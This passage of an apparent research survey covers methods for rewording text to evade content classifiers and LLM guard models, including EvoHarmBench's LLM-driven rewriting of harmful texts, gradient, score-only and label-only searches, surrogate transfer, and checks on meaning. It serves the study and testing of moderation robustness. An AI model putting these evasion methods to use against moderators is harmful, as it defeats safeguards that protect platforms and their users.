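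The 42-point gain combines the effect of rewriting with the effect of learning from feedback. A better control for the feedback would be to rewrite each text twelve times without it and keep the best result. Jian and colleagues report that success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Later strategies may have been better than the first, but luck could also produce a similar curve over repeated attempts, because the rewriting model's output varies and the program keeps whichever strategy scores highest. Testing the final strategies on new texts from the same clusters would help to distinguish these explanations.

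The benchmark also contains no harmless texts, so a moderator that blocked everything would score perfectly. The researchers wrote the moderation prompts themselves, so the figures apply only to these models with those prompts, not to any company's moderation service.

### How far the results depend on the rewriting model

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, comparing and reflecting. Jian and colleagues chose it partly because it refuses less often than leading models. They then tried other models in all three roles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. The success rate fell from 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5.

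GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79.5% of the requests. About 60% of the rest succeeded, so its low overall result comes mostly from these responses, unless the requests it accepted were unusually easy. Changing the comparison model also changes how strictly the benchmark counts successes, so part of the difference between the three models may come from the judging rather than the rewriting.

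The rewrites also partly transferred to moderators not used in the search. Jian and colleagues tested 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which is 66% to 73% of the success rate on the original target. But many of these texts would have passed without rewriting. Compared with each moderator's result in the control, the transferred rewrites raised the success rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, roughly 40% to 50% of the gain from a search aimed at that moderator.

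### Validation against human ratings

Jian and colleagues also checked the intent ratings against human judgement, using 438 rewrites that had passed moderation.

| Automatic rating | People saw harmful intent | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 |

People found harmful intent in 83.8% of the rewrites that the benchmark would count as successes. That is barely above the 81.3% for all 438, and among the rewrites with low ratings it was still 77%. The automatic rating therefore does little to separate rewrites that keep their intent from those that lose it. (The counts also do not quite fit the description of the sample, which should have contained only 260 rewrites rated 0.5 or higher.)

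The researchers conclude that their success rates are a conservative lower bound, because the rating missed 128 harmful rewrites and wrongly accepted only 44. But they deliberately drew half of the sample from rewrites with low ratings, which are much rarer in the main results. If 83.8% of the counted successes are real, the average falls from 80.3% to about 67%. Adding the missed harmful rewrites would raise it again, but these can come only from the remaining 19.7% of texts, some of which the moderators blocked. On these figures, the true average is between 67% and 82%, still far above the 38.4% in the control.

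### Evolution with a population of one

Despite its name, EvoHarmBench is close to hill climbing because of its acceptance rule. The program keeps a single strategy for each cluster, never combines two, and discards every proposal that does not immediately improve the score. On the advert, a program that makes random one-word replacements under this rule finds the right pair one time in three. Otherwise, it gets stuck after replacing A and another word, because undoing an edit would raise the spam score.

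A language model can escape local optima more easily than a program that swaps words, because it can propose a completely different strategy in one step. But the new strategy has to beat the current one immediately, even if the current one has been refined over several rounds. If success levels off after a few rounds, the moderator may have few weaknesses left, or the search may be stuck. Restarting from several different strategies would help to tell which.

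### Loss of diversity

A large population can also end up as many copies of nearly the same text. Suppose only one of Alzantot and colleagues' 60 texts contains a particular edit, all the texts are equally fit, and the program keeps a different text unchanged. Each of the 59 children then has a 1 in 60 chance of inheriting the edit, so the probability that none does is (59/60)^59, or about 37%. In that case the edit is lost unless mutation brings it back. An edit like C in the advert, which helps little until B is also replaced, is at even greater risk because the low fitness of its text makes that text less likely to be chosen as a parent.

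*Quality-diversity* search tries to prevent this by collecting good solutions of different kinds. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into the cells of a grid by features the user chooses, such as the length and tone of a text. The program picks a filled cell at random, mutates its solution, and puts the result in the cell matching its features if that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution. Solutions compete only within their cell, so a weak but unusual one can survive. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) reports that picking cells uniformly at random, without favouring the fittest, works surprisingly well.

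Whether this helps can depend on the choice of features. Suppose the grid for the advert has one cell for texts that change A, one for texts that change B but not A, and one for texts that change only C. The program keeps B and C however well A scores, and each new mutation has a one in three chance of producing the right pair. If the cells instead depend on the number of edits, A takes the only cell for texts with one edit, and the program discards B and C. If it cannot undo edits, it never finds the pair.

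### Evidence for archives

The collection of solutions in the grid is called an *archive*. No one seems to have published a test of an archive against a text content classifier, so the evidence comes from related systems. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a classifier of handwritten digits. The grid sorted images by features such as stroke boldness and the gaps between strokes. Fitness depended on how close the classifier was to choosing the wrong digit. The paper reports that this method found errors across much of the grid, while existing tools found them only in a narrow region.

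They also checked whether their automatic measures of these features agreed with human ratings. The correlation was 0.90 for gaps and 0.67 for boldness, but only 0.05 for smoothness. An archive sorted by this smoothness measure would have varied scores, but people would not see matching differences in the smoothness of its images. Measures of tone or indirectness in text would need the same check.

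Archives are more common in tests of language models that generate text. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), for example, used MAP-Elites to collect adversarial prompts. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, compared an archive method of this kind with ToxSearch and with a version of ToxSearch that divides its population into species. Each species groups similar prompts, and a prompt can displace only others in its species. Each method ran seven times, with 1,000 evaluations per run.

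The methods did not differ reliably in how toxic their most toxic replies were, although seven runs would reveal only large differences. Which method produced more diverse prompts depended on the measure. The archive's 50 best prompts were further apart in meaning on average, while the species method's 50 best formed more separate clusters.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested models that score the steps of a solution to a maths problem, a task closer to classification. They looked for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score, and sorted them into 25 cells by type and size. On one model, adding plausible but empty checking steps after a wrong answer worked 44 times when the solution's score was the average of its step scores, but only once when it was the lowest step score. Retraining on the examples they found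 made the model more robust, but they credit this to the adversarial training rather than the diversity of the archive.

They also proved that the share of cells a search has covered does not limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they treated every visited cell as repaired. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. The archive also holds only the worst failure found so far in each cell, so other texts in the same cell may be worse.

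## How well gradients, scores and labels guide the search

All the searches described so far use the classifier's output to decide which texts to keep and what to try next. A developer can compute gradients, a customer of a moderation service usually gets scores, and an ordinary user sees only a label. Any of these can mislead a search, and a search that fails for this reason looks the same as one that fails because the classifier is robust.

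### HotFlip's estimate

A searcher with access to the model's parameters can estimate the effect of every possible substitution from the gradients, which take one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) developed this method for single characters and then adapted it to words.

They represent each position in the text as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, or every word in the vocabulary. The entry for the character at that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If J is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is, the estimated effect of the replacement is

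change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

The program picks the replacement with the largest estimate, since a higher loss brings the classifier closer to a mistake.

HotFlip needs far fewer passes through the model than a search that scores every edit exactly. For a text of 50 words with 20 substitutes each, scoring every first edit exactly takes 1,000 queries, while HotFlip needs two passes. With a beam of eight and five edits, HotFlip needs 41 forward passes and 33 backward passes, including a final check of the finished texts, while a beam search that scores every candidate needs up to 31,400 queries.

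Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the character version on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, with a beam of ten and at most 10% of the characters changed. For more than 90% of the articles, the search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. The word version produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, from 2% of the film reviews the classifier had got right. But its constraints on meaning and grammar were strict, so the low number is not evidence that the gradients were inaccurate.

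### Large jumps and several edits

HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing a word by extending a straight line from the original text, but the classifier's response may curve between the original word and its substitute. Suppose one part of a spam filter responds to a property v of each word, and its response is tanh(v), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The word "prize" has v = 3, where the curve is almost flat, and its substitute has v = −1. The gradient predicts that the response will fall by about 0.04, but it actually falls by 1.76. The word "today" has v = 0, where the curve is steepest, and its substitute has v = −3. The gradient predicts a fall of 3, but the response falls by only about 1. The estimate therefore ranks replacing "today" far ahead of replacing "prize", although replacing "prize" has the larger effect.

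A small edit to the text can also cause a large change in the network's internal representation. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one character often moved the classifier's representation of a word closer to those of unrelated words than to that of the original.

Combining several edits adds another source of error. On the advert with three editable words, adding the separate effects of replacing B and C predicts a spam score of 0.75, but replacing both gives 0.40. This error would remain even if the estimate for each single edit were exact. HotFlip reduces it by computing new gradients after each edit, so its estimate for C can change once it has replaced B. This helps only if the beam has kept the text with B replaced.

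Even a single inserted character raises the same difficulty, because it moves every later character in the word one place to the right. HotFlip treats the insertion as a series of replacements and adds up their estimated effects. It then divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements, because longer series would otherwise tend to get larger estimates.

Roth and colleagues think that the assumptions behind gradient estimates probably fail in most cases, but note that searches based on them usually succeed anyway. They also describe a compromise in which the program uses gradients to shortlist edits and then checks the real effect of each one. With a shortlist of 20, choosing an edit takes 20 queries and two passes instead of 1,000 queries. The check would correct the overestimate for "today", but it could not help with "prize" if the gradient had left that word off the shortlist.

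### Ranking words with and without gradients

A program can also use gradients to decide which words to edit first. Yoo and colleagues compared this with rankings made by deleting each word or replacing it with the unknown token, and with a random order. Every version then queried the classifier to choose the substitutes. They tested 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and source of substitutes.

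The largest differences appeared with substitutes from HowNet, the dictionary of units of meaning that Zang and colleagues used for their swarm search. These are the success rates:

| Classifier and texts | Unknown token | Deletion | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, business reviews | 92.3% | 91.9% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| BERT, film reviews | 53.6% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| BERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 85.1% | 84.8% | 68.4% | 82.6% |
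| Recurrent network, business reviews | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 81.0% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 68.0% |

Yoo and colleagues report that deletion and unknown-token ranking did as well as gradient ranking or better in 12 of the 15 settings. In their full results, unknown-token ranking did so in 12 settings, but deletion ranking did so in nine. Many of the differences are small. In the ten settings with other substitutes, unknown-token and gradient ranking were never more than 2.2 percentage points apart. Each film-review result is based on 500 texts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

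On sentence pairs, gradient ranking did 14 points worse than editing words in random order, a gap too large to put down to chance. It beat random order in 12 of the other 14 settings. The order can affect the success rate because each edit uses up some of the permitted difference from the original. If the program starts with words whose substitutes achieve little, it may have no room left for a useful edit. This does not explain why gradient ranking produced such a bad order for sentence pairs.

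These results apply to ranking words by the length of their gradients, as Yoo and colleagues did. The length measures how quickly the loss rises when a word's embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest, but the available substitutes may lie in another direction. Suppose one word has a gradient of length 5, but its only substitute moves the embedding at right angles to the gradient. HotFlip's estimate for that edit is zero. Another word has a gradient of length 1 and a substitute that moves the embedding by 2 along the gradient, for an estimate of 2. Ranking by length puts the first word ahead, even though HotFlip would choose the second.

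The ablation shows that an outsider who can see scores loses little by not having the lengths of the gradients, but it does not test using gradients to choose substitutes. Gradient ranking also used fewer queries, averaging 25 per successful attack on the sentence pairs, compared with 47 for ranking by deletion or the unknown token. With very small query budgets, both gradient ranking and random order did better than the other rankings, which use one query per word before making an edit.

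Hiding words can also be more informative than reading the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to later computations. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as ways of finding the words that made a moderation model classify a prompt as unsafe. The hiding method hid each word-like unit in turn and measured the change in score. The model then replaced the selected words to make the prompt harmless, and a second model judged the result. With the smallest editing allowance, hiding words led to an acceptable prompt 37.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for attention. With the largest, the figures were 60.7% and 53.0%. These rewrites removed the harmful meaning on purpose, so they are not adversarial examples, but they test whether a method finds the words responsible for the score.

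### Scores that bunch near 0 and 1

Many newer moderators are *guard models*, language models that developers have trained to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to get a score from such a model. It assigns a raw number, called a logit, to each possible next word. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", the score is

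e^u / (e^u + e^s).

The score depends only on the gap u − s, and it barely changes when the gap is large. A gap of 10 gives a score of 0.99995 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. A service that rounds to two decimal places would return 1.00 for both, so an edit that reduced the gap from 10 to 8 would appear to have no effect. Closer to the threshold, reducing the gap by the same amount, from 2 to 0, lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.50. A searcher who gets unrounded scores can calculate the gap as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, but rounding removes the detail needed to do this accurately.

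Guard models often produce such extreme scores. On one set of prompts, Liu and colleagues found that three of the four models they plotted made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Scores can be even more extreme in models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) measured one such model, which moderates text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, so they give a search little more information than the verdicts do.

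In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) traced how reasoning has this effect by interrupting models after each piece of reasoning and recording the score. In one example, a harmless text's unsafe score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The final score depends largely on the conclusion the model has already written, so it may no longer reflect how close the decision was.

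The same study measured the share of unsafe texts a model catches when its threshold is strict enough to flag at most 1% of safe texts. For a model fine-tuned on safety data, reasoning raised overall accuracy but cut this share from 40.0% to 13.8%. Many of its false alarms had scores as high as its correct detections, so no threshold could separate them.

Chegini and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers ranked texts in much the same order as scores calculated from logits, with an average correlation above 0.8. But the models apparently used too few distinct values for a fine threshold. At the 1% limit, one model without reasoning caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using logits and 10.0% using its stated confidence. On five of the nine datasets, its stated confidence caught none. Having so few distinct values would also leave a search with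 many ties.

Lek and colleagues showed prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time, from left to right, and found that the score often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared. If a text contains two such fragments, a search may face a plateau like the one in Si and Zhang's test, even with access to scores. The score from Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, changed more gradually. This model compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so its score depends less on a single fragment.

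All these measurements compare different texts or different amounts of one text. A search has to rank variants of the same text that differ by a word or two, and a model that separates safe from unsafe texts well could still rank such variants badly.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. About 80% of the texts it gives a spam score of 0.80, for example, should be spam. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that each had an average calibration error above 10%. On prompts designed to get around safety training, one of the most accurate models had a calibration error of 34.9%.

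Poor calibration does not necessarily mislead a greedy or beam search, because these searches use only the order of the scores. A standard correction called temperature scaling divides the gap between the two logits by a constant, which changes every score except 0.50 but keeps the texts in the same order. In Na's study, temperature scaling reduced one model's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. A greedy search using unrounded scores would make the same choices before and after the correction.

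Four of the 13 guard models that Lek and colleagues compared also show that good calibration and good ranking don't always go together. Ranking quality here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every unsafe text scores higher than every safe one.

| Guard model | Ranking quality (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% |
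| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% |

Qwen3Guard was the best of all 13 models at ranking texts but had the largest calibration error of these four. Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest calibration error of the 13 but was ninth at ranking.

Some searches use the size of the scores, not just their order. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues chooses parents in proportion to their fitness, so from the three single edits to the advert it picks A 46% of the time. Suppose another filter puts the edits in the same order but gives spam scores of 0.91, 0.96 and 0.9775. The fitness values are then 0.09, 0.04 and 0.0225, and the algorithm picks A 59% of the time, so the population would lose its variety sooner. Rollout averages and the ranking in PWWS also depend on the size of the scores.

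Score values also matter because the search succeeds when a score crosses a threshold. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard model's confidence scores were not stable across different interfaces, such as one that supplies a written policy along with the text. A text that passes with a score of 0.45 in a developer's test setup may therefore fail in the finished product.

### Noisy readings

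A conventional classifier gives practically the same score each time it processes the same text, but a language model that writes out its reasoning can give different verdicts because it normally chooses some of its words at random. Na had one reasoning model judge each input five times. Two judgements of the same input disagreed 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images.

These averages could understate the problem for a search. If the model were completely consistent on 95% of texts and equally likely to give either verdict on the other 5%, two judgements of the same text would also disagree 2.5% of the time on average. A search edits a text until it is close to the threshold, where inconsistent verdicts are most likely.

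Noise in the scores can reverse the order of two edits. Suppose A and B have true scores of 0.70 and 0.80, but each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or 0.14, and the order comes out wrong 24% of the time. Averaging four readings of each text halves the error and reduces this to 8%, but takes eight queries instead of two. This can also be slow, since Na's reasoning model took about ten seconds per verdict and would need about 11 hours to read 1,000 candidates four times each, one reading at a time.

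The problem gets worse when a program picks the best of many candidates, because it tends to pick one with a reading that is low by chance. If 100 candidates all have a true score of 0.70 and the error is the same as before, the lowest reading will on average be 2.5 standard deviations, or about 0.25, below the true score. That puts it at about 0.45, which is below the advert's threshold of 0.50. There is a 90% chance that at least one candidate appears to pass, although none has a true score below the threshold.

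The remedy is to test the winner again and ignore the reading that got it selected. A text whose true score is 0.70 has only a 2% chance of passing a single fresh test. Averaging more readings during the search also helps, but does not remove the bias. With four readings per candidate, the best of 100 still appears about 0.13 better than its true score.

If the live moderator is just as noisy, a lucky pass does get the message through once, but it shows that the moderator is inconsistent, not that it reliably misjudges this wording. A developer who wants to report a success rate should therefore resubmit each successful text several times and count how often it passes.

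### Searching with verdicts alone

A search with label-only access can start from a text that already passes, as Lowd and Meek's did for spam filters. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* describes a method of this kind for neural classifiers, which has three stages:

1. **Finding a text that passes.** The program replaces randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms, one after another, until the verdict changes or it has replaced 30% of the words.
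2. **Restoring words.** It tests what happens if it puts back each original word separately. It then restores those that did not bring back the old verdict, starting with the one that makes the text most similar to the original, and stops when the next restoration would get the text blocked.
3. **Improving the remaining edits.** A genetic algorithm looks for better synonyms or further words to restore. It keeps only texts that pass, and their fitness is an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

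Here the search uses the classifier's verdict only to filter texts, and ranks them by the similarity measure. This ranking gives the search a graded signal without further queries to the classifier, though the measure may not accurately reflect how similar the texts are in meaning.

The advert shows why working backwards can help. Suppose the program replaces A, then B, then C, and the text passes only after the third replacement. That text breaks the limit of two edits, but the program can start from it and restore one word at a time. Restoring B or C gets the advert blocked, with scores of 0.65 and 0.62. Restoring A leaves B and C replaced, and the text still passes. The program finds the right pair without seeing any scores, using three queries for the replacements and three for the restorations, whereas greedy search had full access to the scores and failed after five queries.

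For a text of 50 words, the first two stages take at most about 45 queries, since the program replaces no more than 15 words. The genetic stage can take far more, because it runs for up to 100 rounds and one mutation may test 50 synonyms. The program tests all these synonyms before choosing the most similar one that passes. Sorting them by similarity before testing would save queries, because the program could stop at the first synonym that passes.

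The random start limits what the search can find. Suppose the advert had a fourth editable word, D, and replacing D alone were enough to pass. If the program began with B and C replaced, it would never find this, because the later stages revisit only the words changed at the start. Running the search again from several random starts would help. The search can also fail in the first stage if none of the texts it tries pass. With noise, one lucky pass can lead the program to restore a word that needed to stay replaced, and all later steps then build on the mistake.

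A search can also combine pass/fail verdicts into something like a score. EvoHarmBench judges each rewriting strategy by its results on a group of up to 25 texts, so a strategy can improve gradually even though each text only passes or fails. The pass rate is still a rough guide, with a standard error of 10 percentage points for 25 independent texts and a true pass rate of 50%.

### Surrogate classifiers

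A searcher who lacks gradients, scores or enough queries can search on a *surrogate*, another classifier that is meant to behave like the target. It may be a public model or one the searcher has trained on the target's verdicts. A surrogate predicts how the target would judge the current text, whereas a learned value function predicts where further edits will lead. The searcher can run HotFlip or a wide beam search on the surrogate without querying the target, then submit only the results to the target. If the target also misclassifies them, the attack has *transferred*.

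*White-to-Black* (2019) trains a second model on HotFlip's output. This model can then propose edits for attacks on classifiers whose gradients the attacker can't access.

Transfer is plausible because classifiers built on the same pretrained models may make the same mistakes, and EvoHarmBench's rewrites partly carried over to other moderators. The paper on label-only search objects that training a surrogate takes a lot of resources, and that the approach relies on adversarial examples transferring between classifiers with different designs. But the surrogate only has to be trained once. If training takes 5,000 verdicts from the target and the searcher then attacks 1,000 texts, it adds only five queries per text.

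Transfer fails when the search exploits an error that only the surrogate makes. The arithmetic is the same as for noisy readings. Suppose 100 candidates all score 0.70 on the target, and the surrogate's scores differ from these by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The candidate with the lowest surrogate score will get about 0.45 and pass the surrogate, but the target will block it. Scoring it on the surrogate again gives the same result, so only a query to the target can reveal the error. A wider search on the surrogate finds more such errors.

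A search that stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes is also fragile, because the result sits just past the surrogate's threshold and a small difference between the surrogate and the target can reverse the label. Continuing until the surrogate misclassifies the input with high confidence gives more margin but usually takes more edits. The searcher can also submit several candidates. If each of ten had an independent 20% chance of transferring, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Ten variants that differ by a single synonym would probably succeed or fail together, so the candidates need to be as different as possible.

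## Checking that an evading text keeps its meaning

A rewording that gets past a classifier shows an error only if the text is still unwanted. Suppose an advert tells people to buy pills, and a search replaces "buy" with "avoid". If the spam filter accepts the new text, its verdict is correct. A search therefore needs evidence, beyond the classifier's output, that the edited text still means what the original meant.

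A *false success* is a harmless text that passes both the classifier and an automatic check of its meaning. It raises the attack success rate without exposing any fault in the classifier.

### Why searches collect false successes

One of the easiest ways to lower a text's score is to remove whatever makes it unwanted, so edits that fool a classifier are more likely than other edits to have changed the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. Successful attempts kept the original sentiment 58% of the time, while unsuccessful ones apparently did so 90% of the time.

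If the meaning check is weak, a stronger search is more likely to produce a false success. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of texts that have lost their meaning, and its errors are independent. If a search finds 10 texts that pass the classifier but have lost their harmful meaning, there is a 40% chance that at least one also passes the check. If it finds 100, the chance is 99.4%. The search would then report a success even if no real adversarial example existed.

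In effect, the search has found an error in the meaning check rather than in the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing for such errors by attacking the checks directly.

### Automatic checks and their blind spots

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding distance | How close the two swapped words are, ignoring context | A near-synonym with the wrong sense for the sentence |
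| Part of speech | Whether both words are nouns, verbs and so on | "Buy" becoming "avoid" |
| Sentence encoder | How close numerical representations of the two texts are | An antonym among many unchanged words |
| BERTScore | How well each word matches its closest counterpart in the other text | The same |
| BLEURT | A neural network's estimate of how similar people would find the texts | A reversed sentence in a long text |
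| Edit distance | How many characters differ | A changed date or a missing "not" |
| Perplexity | How predictable the altered text is to a language model | A fluent text with the opposite meaning |
| Language-model judge | A model's answer to a question about the two texts | Depends on the model and the question |

Developers limit how far a replacement word's embedding can be from the original's by setting either a minimum cosine similarity s or a maximum distance d. For embeddings of length 1, d = √(2 − 2s), so a minimum similarity of 0.9 equals a maximum distance of about 0.45. TextFooler uses an embedding whose designers pushed synonyms together and antonyms apart, but it still compares words out of context. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to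 a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". That edit also passed TextFooler's checks on part of speech and sentence similarity.

Sentence encoders give high similarity scores to almost any two texts that differ by only a few words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A similarity threshold cannot separate good substitutes from bad ones when their scores are this close.

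BERTScore has a similar problem because it averages over words. If 19 of 20 words match perfectly and the replaced word matches at 0.5, the average is 0.975. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, preferred BLEURT because it agrees better with human judgement and its training data include contradictions. But they applied it to one sentence at a time and averaged the scores. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, and an edit reverses the meaning of the sixth so that it scores 0.3, the average is still 0.88.

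Perplexity does not involve the original text at all. For a text of N words, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word i given the words before it)),

so a lower value means more predictable wording. It can filter out garbled text, but "avoid these pills" may be just as predictable as "buy these pills".

The checks can also reject good rewordings. A faithful paraphrase may have a large edit distance from the original, and a clumsy sentence can have high perplexity even if every reader understands it.

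### The BODEGA score

BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built for attacks on misinformation classifiers, combines three measures into one score:

BODEGA score = verdict changed (1 or 0) × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The BODEGA score is the product of a verdict term, semantic similarity and character similarity. The verdict term is 1 if the edit changes the classifier's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, and character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. For example, suppose an edit changes the verdict, gets a BLEURT score of 0.8, and replaces 10 characters in a 100-character text. Its character similarity is 0.9, so its BODEGA score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

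The researchers chose this design to avoid setting a minimum similarity, since they saw no easy way to choose one that guarantees the original label still applies. But a high score doesn't guarantee that either. Changing one digit of a year in the same text gives a character similarity of 0.99. If the BLEURT score is 0.85, the BODEGA score is 0.84. This is higher than the score for the first edit, even if the first edit kept the meaning and the new year made a false claim true.

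An attack's overall result is its average score over all the texts it tried, with failures counted as zero. An attack that fools the classifier on every text but scores 0.5 each time therefore gets nearly the same result as one that fools it on half the texts with near-perfect scores. BODEGA also reports the separate measures, which a reader needs to tell the two attacks apart.

It can be hard to judge whether a small edit preserves meaning. In one of the benchmark's examples, BERT-ATTACK replaced "despite" with "given" at the start of a sentence, which changed a propaganda classifier's output. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning. The new word turns a contrast into a reason, which is arguably not a small change, but the sentence still contains the loaded language that made it propaganda.

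### Success under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge texts from two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings on each of 100 successful examples. Each person saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers set an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70.

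The wording of the question put to human raters matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

They then looked for automatic limits that matched these judgements. People rated pairs of words, and the researchers raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They also tested five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98. Finally, they added a grammar checker and ran TextFooler's search again on BERT. (They did not collect meaning ratings for the last two datasets.)

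| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker to only 11.6%.

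Morris and colleagues measured how well the surviving texts kept their meaning, but not how many faithful texts the stricter limits rejected, so the drop does not show that nearly all of TextFooler's earlier successes were false. In one review, TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair paraphrase, but under the stricter limits the search found no evading text for that review.

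The experiment also compared two searches under the strict limits. On short film reviews, the genetic algorithm used about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's greedy search and succeeded slightly more often (12.0% versus 10.6%). People rated its texts 4.11 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.06 for the greedy search. So the larger search did not produce less faithful texts under the strict limits. The researchers did not collect these ratings under the looser limits, where false successes are more likely.

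### What readers make of altered texts

In a larger survey, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) asked 378 people to label reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews of at most 50 words, one at a time, and marked each as positive or negative. No one saw two versions of the same review.

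Participants gave altered texts the original label 71.9% of the time, so 28.1% apparently changed class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts. If every edit either preserved or reversed the sentiment, and participants made mistakes at that rate in both cases, about 22% of the altered texts actually changed class.

The results varied greatly between attacks:

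| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search | Readers gave the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Word embedding | Genetic | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | Word embedding | Greedy | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | Word embedding | Greedy | 85.9% |
| FGA | Word embedding | Genetic | 84.2% |
| PWWS | Thesaurus | Greedy | 74.8% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Language model | Greedy | 71.1% |
| PSO | Dictionary of units of meaning | Swarm | 63.5% |
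| BAE | Language model | Greedy | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Language model | Greedy | 55.4% |
| Unaltered texts | – | – | 88.8% |

The source of the substitutes seems to matter more than the search method. All four attacks that used a word embedding came close to the result for unaltered texts, whether their search was greedy or genetic. BAE and CLARE, which take their substitutes from a language model's predictions for the context, did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

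Participants also thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found clearest.

The survey's findings on grammar are less reliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of altered texts with grammatical errors, and found fewer errors in texts with more changed words. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, and the researchers may have counted "yes" as reporting an error, which would explain both findings. A separate question avoids this problem by asking participants to compare the original and altered texts. Participants said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while an automatic grammar checker found any errors at all in only 17.7%.

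### Human ratings in the InCrediblAE competition

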